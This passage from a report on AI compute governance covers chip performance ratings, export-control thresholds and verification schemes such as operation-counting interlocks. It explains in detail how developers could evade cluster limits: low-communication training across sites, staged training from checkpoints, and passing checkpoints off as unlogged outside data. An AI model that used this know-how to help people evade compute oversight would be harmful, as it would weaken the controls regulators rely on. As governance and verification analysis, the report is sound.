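| 16-bit, dense | 0.989 × 10¹⁵ | 1,011 |
| 16-bit, sparse | 1.979 × 10¹⁵ | 505 |
| 8-bit, dense | 1.979 × 10¹⁵ | 505 |
| 8-bit, sparse | 3.958 × 10¹⁵ | 252 |

The choice of number format changes the total FLOP/s by a factor of four, far more than any plausible error in the clock speed. This matters in practice because DeepSeek reported that it trained DeepSeek-V3 mostly with 8-bit multiplications. A limit in 16-bit FLOP/s can still work if everybody understands that the cluster may perform twice as many 8-bit operations.

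A rule that counts only one number format gives manufacturers a reason to build chips that are slow in that format and fast in the others. Disabling the 16-bit circuits wouldn't prevent 16-bit arithmetic, because software can split a multiplication of two 16-bit integers into four 8-bit ones. At its 8-bit rate, an H100 could still do about 5 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit multiplications and additions per second, half its normal 16-bit rate.

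### Total processing performance

US export rules account for different number formats by scoring each chip on total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. The format with the highest result sets the score. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and the rate is for dense computation, which excludes speedups from skipping zeros. The H100 scores about 15,800 at both 8 and 16 bits, because it performs twice as many operations per second at 8 bits. If a future chip were unusually fast with 4-bit numbers, its 4-bit rate would determine its score.

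The October 2023 rules put a data-centre chip in the most tightly controlled class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP per square millimetre of chip) is at least 5.92. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) also lists a lower class for less powerful chips.

The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review for exports to China if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. It names the Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a 16-bit peak of about 1,307 trillion FLOP/s, which gives a TPP of about 20,900. That is less than half a per cent below the threshold, so a small error in the rating could change whether the chip qualifies for case-by-case review.

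In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) set a limit on a whole group of chips. The rule formally rescinded the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion and introduced "aggregate TPP", the sum of the chips' TPP values. Exporters now need a licence to send controlled chips to a data centre outside the United States if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit FLOP/s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate of about 750 H100s or H200s, though the more exact figure for the H100 is 758.

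This is the summation rule in current law, although it triggers a licence requirement instead of capping a cluster. It also counts computing power by customer, so a building with 10,000 H100s stays below the threshold if the restricted customers can use only 700 of them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule is unclear on whether operators have to add up the computing power of separate restricted customers. Two customers with 400 H100s each would exceed the threshold together but not separately.

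An operator also cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the chips between buildings. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that separate sites count together if they are networked to operate as a single pool. The published summaries of this definition do not mention a minimum link speed, so it may cover sites that an engineer would not consider one cluster.

The rule relies on the manufacturer's ratings and on what exporters and data-centre operators know about their customers, not on direct measurement of the 12 million TPP. If an operator can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the exporter knew about the restricted use. Cloud providers already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, and Ansari considers these records usable today. But each provider's records cover only its own machines, and a dishonest provider could falsify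 them.

### Checking a cluster against a limit of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

Suppose a regulator limits clusters to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for dense 16-bit operations, equivalent to 16 million TPP. At 0.989 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, a cluster could have up to 1,011 H100s. The same chips can perform about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second with 8-bit numbers.

If the chips may be up to 10% faster than their rating, because of a higher clock speed or a few reactivated processing blocks, the regulator has to count each H100 at 1.088 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and only 919 are certain to stay under the limit. The margin has to apply to the whole sum because a rating error normally affects every chip of the same model in the same direction. If each chip's speed instead varied independently by around 5%, the errors would mostly average out, and the total for a thousand chips would vary by only about 0.16%.

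A mixed cluster is no harder to check. An A100 has a 16-bit peak of 0.312 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so 600 H100s and 1,000 A100s have a total of:

600 × 0.989 × 10¹⁵ + 1,000 × 0.312 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 9.05 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

That is within the limit and leaves room for 95 more H100s. With the 10% margin, the total rises to 9.96 × 10¹⁷, which leaves room for only three more.

The regulator should worry more about getting the chip model wrong. If the thousand A100s were actually H100s, the total would be 1.58 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than 1.5 times the limit. The regulator should therefore check which model each chip is before checking how fast that model can run.

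For chips already in use, the best available upper bound is probably the manufacturer's rating, recalculated to assume the highest possible clock speed and count every block that might work. Inspectors could take a few chips apart to check the design, and use the power supply to look for gross errors. An American regulator could do this for Nvidia's chips fairly soon, but a Chinese regulator would have much more reason to insist on examining the design itself.

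### How much work a rate limit allows

A rate limit does not directly limit how much arithmetic goes into a model. The amount is the peak rate multiplied by utilisation, the share of the peak that the chips actually achieve, and by time. A cluster at the limit of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, can perform:

10¹⁸ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is nearly as much as the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek-V3's main training run took, according to DeepSeek's figures. An owner could therefore train a similar model in about three months without breaking the limit.

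At the same utilisation, the cluster would take 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training runs. It would take 289 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and 79 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the level at which Miotti and colleagues, and also Aguirre, propose bans. The same limit would therefore make the largest of these runs impractical but hardly affect the smallest.

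The owner also controls utilisation. Better software that raised it from 40% to 50% would get 25% more work from the same hardware, and a regulator could not detect the change by inspecting the chips. A cautious regulator would assume 100% utilisation, which would allow the cluster to perform 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. If the rating covers only the 16-bit format, 8-bit training could double that figure.

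An owner who is willing to wait can also save a half-trained model and keep training it for as long as the hardware lasts. To prevent this, a treaty would also need to limit total operations and include a way to count them across all the chips and clusters used to train the model.

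## Whether several small clusters can do the work of a large one

Suppose every cluster in a country has a complete member list, accurate ratings and a total capacity below the limit. An owner with ten such clusters could still train a single model on all of them by exchanging updates over ordinary internet connections. An owner with one cluster could train the same model in ten stages and declare each stage as a separate run. In either case, no cluster would break the limit, but the model would receive ten times as much computation as the regulator intended.

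O'Gara and colleagues expect training across many sites to weaken cluster limits and workload reports the most, because it may make a cluster's effective size hard to detect. They think it would affect licences and location checks less, since these apply to each chip wherever it is. They also note that AI developers have a strong interest in training across several smaller sites, so methods for doing this are likely to improve even if nobody wants to evade a limit.

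Joint training is fairly easy to cover in a legal definition but difficult to detect. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, chips already count as one cluster if any network lets them perform a workload together.

### How low-communication training works

In ordinary training across several clusters, each cluster's copy of the model stays identical to the others, because the clusters average their updates after every step. Low-communication training lets the copies drift apart for a while. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It works as follows:

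1. Every cluster starts with the same parameters, θ, and receives a different part of the training text.
2. Each cluster trains its own copy for H steps without contacting the others. Cluster m ends up with parameters θₘ.
3. Each cluster calculates the difference θ − θₘ, which summarises everything its copy has learned in those H steps.
4. The clusters exchange these differences and average them. With M clusters, the average is Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] / M.
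5. A second algorithm, the outer optimiser, uses Δ to update θ. It has momentum, which means that it also carries over part of the previous rounds' changes. All clusters adopt the new parameters and start the next round.

The clusters exchange data once every H training steps instead of after each one, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. But the data still arrives all at once, and the chips wait for it. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times. The clusters also keep training while a fragment is in transit, so a slow link can carry a steady flow of data without delaying them.

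Compression reduces the traffic further. A cluster can send each number with fewer bits, or send only the largest changes. With a technique called error feedback, it can also store whatever it left out and add that to its next update, so that small changes are delayed instead of lost.

The original DiLoCo still makes fast clusters wait for slow ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this wait. A central program collects fragments of the model from whichever groups of chips are ready and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. The other groups keep training and catch up later. The system also worked with two kinds of TPU that ran at different speeds. An owner could therefore combine new chips with older ones that have no means of enforcing a limit.

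### What these methods have achieved

INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect trained in 2024, showed that the approach could work over the internet for a model of 10 billion parameters. It used up to 14 groups of eight H100s. In each round, the chips computed for about 38 minutes (100 steps) and then communicated for about 8.3 minutes, so they spent 82% of the time computing.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes a training run that its developers say is the largest of this kind. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, using up to 20 groups of at least eight Nvidia B200s each. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a validator program checked whether each group's updates improved the model. The groups exchanged updates every 30 steps. Communication took 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of computing, so the chips were busy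 94.5% of the time.

This run used a compression method called SparseLoCo, from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). Each group sends only one in 64 of its changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This is about 146 times less data than sending every change at 32 bits.

Lidin and colleagues report link speeds of at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but these are too slow for the reported times. With the stated compression, one group's update is about 2 gigabytes, which would take 143 seconds to upload at 110 megabits per second. Downloading the updates of 19 other groups would take another ten minutes. The times would roughly fit if the speeds were in megabytes rather than megabits per second, which would make them eight times as fast. The run is good evidence that a link of several gigabits per second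 is enough, but weaker evidence that a household connection would be.

Covenant-72B scored about as well on two tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary data centre on almost twice as many tokens. It scored 67.1% against Llama's 65.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 80.6% against 84.3% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a controlled comparison, because the training data and methods also differed. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and the best models today score much higher.

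Another group had less success. It trained Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters, over the internet on 1.2 trillion tokens, and the model scored 24.2% on MMLU. Guessing would score about 25%, since each question has four answer choices.

Douillard and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training the same models with their method and with ordinary training. With eight groups of chips, their method performed about as well for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. In a longer run, with 5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, it averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 for ordinary training. They report that their method needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth. This is plausible, because exchanging one of 24 fragments at each step and reducing each number from 16 bits to 4 would cut the traffic by a factor of 96.

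In their tests, simple compression of the updates to 4 bits per number increased the model's error by only 0.09%, but compression to 2 bits increased it by 32% and to 1 bit by 83%. Covenant-72B could use 2 bits because it also used error feedback.

The table compares the training compute of these runs with that of DeepSeek-V3, counting six operations per parameter per token. More detail on Agora, the last of the small runs, appears below.

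| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Groups of chips | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 14 | 6 × 10²² |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, longer run | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 8 | 3 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | up to 20 | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Agora | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 | 2.6 × 10²² |
| DeepSeek-V3, in one cluster | 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

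Training Covenant-72B took about half of the 10²⁴ FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would ban training runs, and about 1/2,000 of the 10²⁷ FLOP threshold proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre. The objection that several small clusters can do the work of a large one is therefore a practical concern at the lowest threshold, but applying it to the highest is still an extrapolation.

### What a bandwidth limit can still prevent

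The updates for a model with 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Sending them over a link of 1 gigabit per second takes 1,600 seconds, or 400 seconds at 4 bits per parameter. The table shows how much of the time the chips spend computing if one training step takes 10 seconds and they wait during each exchange.

| Size of the updates | Exchange after every step | Exchange after every 500 steps |
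|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, 200 GB | 0.6% | 76% |
| 4 bits, 50 GB | 2.4% | 93% |

Exchanging updates after every step is impractical, even with compression, but exchanging them every 500 steps is workable. If the clusters kept training during the exchange, they would spend almost no time waiting. They would then need to send 50 gigabytes every 5,000 seconds, an average of 80 megabits per second. With many clusters, the traffic could be about twice as high, depending on how they average the updates.

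No run described here has used an interval of 500 steps for such a large model. Lidin and colleagues say that even INTELLECT-1's interval of 100 steps came with some loss of quality. But SparseLoCo's compression would give a similar result with an interval of only 30 steps. It would shrink the updates to about 2.7 gigabytes, which would take 22 seconds to send after 300 seconds of computing.

Infrequent exchanges largely defeat the limit on external bandwidth that the Bureau of Industry and Security suggested for pods. At 1 gigabyte per second, the 16-bit updates take 200 seconds to send, so two pods that exchange them every 500 steps would wait less than 4% of the time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that a bandwidth limit works by making communication take more than 99% of the time, so any method that cuts communication removes most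 of the delay. According to the report, developers can probably also combine some of these methods, such as infrequent exchanges and compression.

A regulator could respond by lowering the bandwidth limit. To make clusters that exchange 4-bit updates every 500 steps wait 90% of the time, the limit would have to be about 1.1 megabytes per second. But Cankaya and colleagues' worst-case estimate is that a cluster of 256 H100s might need around 100 megabytes per second to send text to its customers. The lower limit would therefore severely restrict the legitimate business of many small clusters. The regulator would also have to lower it again whenever somebody found a better way to compress updates.

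A limit of 1 gigabyte per second is still somewhat useful because it rules out the ordinary method of training, so the owner has to use one that is harder to run and less well tested at large scale. The limit also makes instruments easier to place on the external links. But it can't by itself guarantee that two clusters are working separately. O'Gara and colleagues list the right bandwidth limit and pod size as an open research question, and the answer depends on training methods that change every year.

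### How memory and efficiency hold small clusters back

In DiLoCo, every cluster has to store a complete copy of the model and the rest of the training state, such as the optimiser's running averages. This comes to about a terabyte for a model with 70 billion parameters, so 100 billion parameters would need around 1.4 terabytes. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, some of which is needed for intermediate results. A memory limit at this level therefore restricts each cluster to models not much larger than Covenant-72B, unless the owner stores the training state more compactly.

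An owner could train a small model for longer, but with diminishing returns. A common rule of thumb is that training uses computing power best at about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters should get 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. To spend 10²⁶ FLOP on the same model, the owner would need 238 trillion tokens, which is 170 times as many and about 16 times as many as DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3.

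DeepSeek-V3 would be even harder to fit into a small cluster, because the cluster would have to store all 671 billion parameters, not just the active ones. The training state would take up more than nine terabytes, which would fit in a pod of 256 H100s with about 20 terabytes of memory. Memory is therefore a serious obstacle under Scher and colleagues' limit of sixteen H100s but much less of one under the larger limits.

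Owners can get around the memory limit by dividing the model between clusters. Each cluster holds some of the model's layers, passes its intermediate results to the next cluster and receives corrections in return. *Agora* (2026) describes a run of this kind from July 2026, in which 330 contributors trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. The model's error was close to that of a comparable model trained on a single cluster.

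Larger models are easier to divide in this way over slow links, even though data has to cross the links at every step. The data sent between two clusters grows in proportion to the model's width, which is the number of values that represent each token inside it. The arithmetic in each layer grows with the square of the width. If the width doubles, each cluster has four times as much work per token but only twice as much data to send, so at the same chip speed it needs half the bandwidth. Giving each cluster more layers also reduces the bandwidth it needs. *Agora* adds that this analysis covers only computing and communication, and that other parts of the system may not scale as easily.

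The run was small. Averaged over 40 days, its 2.6 × 10²² FLOP comes to 7.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which 19 H100s could provide at 40% utilisation. The 330 contributors together did about as much work as one cluster slightly above Scher and colleagues' limit. The run shows that the memory limit is not absolute, but it doesn't show that anyone could evade it at a useful scale.

Adding more clusters also makes training less effective. When many copies of a model learn from different text, they drift apart, and averaging them produces a less useful model than the same amount of training in one place. In Douillard and colleagues' tests with a 2-billion-parameter model, moving from two groups to eight made no clear difference, but sixteen gave slightly worse results. They expect larger models and longer training to reduce this loss.

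Very large runs would need far more clusters than the runs with complete copies of the model, none of which had more than about 20. A cluster limited to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need 79 years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP at 40% utilisation, so an owner who wanted to finish in a year would need at least 79 clusters. A lower capacity limit would increase the number of clusters, and with it the number of buildings, staff and purchases that could expose the owner.

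In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) extrapolated from small experiments and estimated that small clusters could together exceed the compute thresholds in current rules and proposals. He estimated that memory would constrain these clusters and that efficiency would fall as their number grew. He therefore recommended a memory threshold, chip tracking and inspections.

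### One cluster, many stages

Training in stages requires almost no skill, unlike low-communication training. Developers routinely save a copy of a model during training, called a checkpoint, so they can resume after a fault. An owner can also use the checkpoint to start what looks like a new run. If a rule limits each run to 10²⁴ FLOP, the owner can train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP over ten runs without any of them breaking the rule.

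An operator can do a large computation on a small permitted cluster by splitting it into successive runs, each continuing from the last. A capacity limit slows this down but doesn't stop it. Records of which chips worked together don't reveal it either, because every run uses the same chips in the same permitted cluster. The regulator needs to know whether the second run started with the results of the first.

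Petrie and Aarne propose one method for both joint training and training in stages. Their system counts all the operations that could have contributed to a piece of data, wherever and whenever they took place, instead of measuring the size of a cluster. A finished model would then come with a signed record of the computation behind it.

### Counting the operations behind an output

The count relies on an interlock, a guarantee processor through which all data to and from an AI chip has to pass. Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock can keep an accurate count of the operations on its own chip. It might get this from performance counters, from the code that the chip runs or from its power use. The count then spreads through the cluster as follows:

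1. At the start, the operator switches each chip off long enough to erase its memory, so no earlier results can remain there.
2. When the chip restarts, its interlock creates a new random session identifier and sets the count for that session to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data, the interlock puts its entire log in front of the data. The log lists every source that could have influenced the data, with a separate count for each.
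4. The interlock at the receiving chip reads the log and adds any sources missing from its own. If a source is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The separate counts prevent the system from counting the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a single total, B would report 3,000 operations. A would add these to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000 between them. With a count for each source, the logs develop like this:

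| Event | Log at chip A | Log at chip B |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

When A receives the last message, it already has a count of 2,000 for itself, so it adds only B's 1,000 and gets the correct total of 3,000. If A then performs another 500 operations and contacts B again, B replaces A's old count of 2,000 with 2,500. The order and number of messages do not affect the total.

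The count also works between clusters. If two clusters exchange updates with their logs attached, each log soon includes the other cluster's work, and their combined work counts toward the limit for a single run. When an owner saves a model, the interlock signs a certificate containing the full log. To load the model into another cluster later, the owner must provide the certificate, and the count continues from there. Because the certificate lists each source separately, the system can combine several files from the same cluster without counting their shared history twice.

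The log is fairly small. Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session identifier and 12 bytes for the count, plus one bit to show whether the source is a chip or outside data. For a million chips, this comes to about 28 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30. Twelve bytes can hold a number up to about 8 × 10²⁸, which is more than any of the proposed limits.

A 30-megabyte log is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange in large transfers, but chips also send many much smaller messages. Sending the full log before each one would slow down a very large cluster. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate devices could summarise the counts for groups of chips. A capacity limit would also help, because a cluster of 1,000 chips needs a log of only 28 kilobytes.

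If a chip keeps computing during a long transfer, the last part of the data may depend on operations that took place after the interlock wrote the log. The interlock can add an allowance for these operations in advance and stop the transfer if the chip exceeds it. Any resulting error in the count does not build up over many transfers, because the receiving interlock keeps only the highest count for each source.

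The result is an upper bound on the work that could have influenced the data, and it may be much too high. If a chip processes customers' questions for a week and then joins a training run, the count includes the whole week's operations unless the operator restarts the chip first. The count can also miss some work, such as the failed attempts at producing training examples that Petrie and Aarne mention. These never leave the chip but may have helped the developer find the successful ones.

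### Data that arrives without a log

The biggest loophole is data from outside, such as training text, images and customers' questions, which has no log. An owner could pass off a checkpoint or another cluster's updates as ordinary training data, and the interlock would then count none of the computing that produced them.

In the first of two defences that Petrie and Aarne suggest, the interlock hashes all incoming data and logs the hash and the amount of data. An auditor separately inspects the data, perhaps by checking random samples and their sources, and signs the hash to confirm that people produced the data. Anyone who examines the log later can check that each hash has an auditor's signature. The system could let in small amounts of data without an explanation, as long as it kept a running total of them.

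Somebody has to look at what the data contains, because an auditor can't rely on the amount alone. At four million tokens per step and four bytes per token, 500 steps of training use 8 gigabytes of text. The updates for a model with 100 billion parameters would take up only 2.7 gigabytes with SparseLoCo's compression.

Certifying that people produced the data is also becoming harder, because much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models. Developers also deliberately train new models on the output of existing ones. Under Petrie and Aarne's rule, the operations behind the old model should count toward the new one, because they influenced its training data. But text copied from a website has no log, and an auditor may be unable to tell which model wrote it.

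The second defence is to admit outside data only after a delay. The auditor confirms that the data's hash existed a certain time ago, without inspecting the data itself. A public blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to rewrite, could provide this confirmation instead. The rule would admit old books and web pages but block a checkpoint saved yesterday.

In Petrie and Aarne's example, a system stops each run at 10²⁶ FLOP and requires outside data to be three months old. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP then takes ten runs with nine three-month waits between them, or 27 months plus the time the runs take. Petrie and Aarne say at least 30 months, which counts ten waits.

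Running for longer can easily make up the difference. A cluster at Aguirre's upper limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, with 40% utilisation, needs 29 days for each run, or about nine and a half months for all ten. The waits would extend this to about three years. The cluster wouldn't have to stand idle during the waits, though. It could train four models in rotation, working on the other three while each checkpoint waited.

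The limit on each run also has to suit the limit on capacity. A cluster of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would take almost eight years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so a three-month wait afterwards would hardly matter. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per run, each run would take 29 days and the waits would have the same effect, as in the larger example.

Petrie and Aarne think that a delay of even a few seconds might be enough to disrupt clusters that train together. That is true of ordinary training, where the chips exchange data many times a minute. But if two clusters exchange updates every 500 steps, they compute for 83 minutes between exchanges, and a five-second delay would barely slow them. Disrupting them would take a delay of hours or days. The interlock could not simply hold the data for that long, because at 1 gigabyte per second it would need 3.6 terabytes of storage for every hour of delay. Checking the age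 of each hash would avoid this, but customers who send questions to a model can't wait hours for an answer. Their questions would need a separate allowance, too small for anyone to use for updates.

### What nobody has built yet

Petrie and Aarne present this system as a sketch, and most of what it depends on doesn't exist. The interlock is still a proposal, and so is a trustworthy way to count a single chip's operations, which they assume is available.

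Even with a working interlock, someone would have to run the audits. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, and no organisation today certifies where such data comes from for this purpose. An auditor checking samples would need access to data that companies regard as a trade secret. A delay requires less access, but someone would still have to decide how long it should be for each kind of data.

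A single chip with a compromised interlock could also make the count too low. It could act as a bridge, removing the log from another cluster's updates and presenting them as its own work. Older chips have no interlock, so their operations would never enter the log, and their results would arrive as outside data. Until most of the world's AI chips had interlocks, an owner could do part of the training on chips that don't log their operations, and the regulator would have to rely on the audits and delays to detect this.
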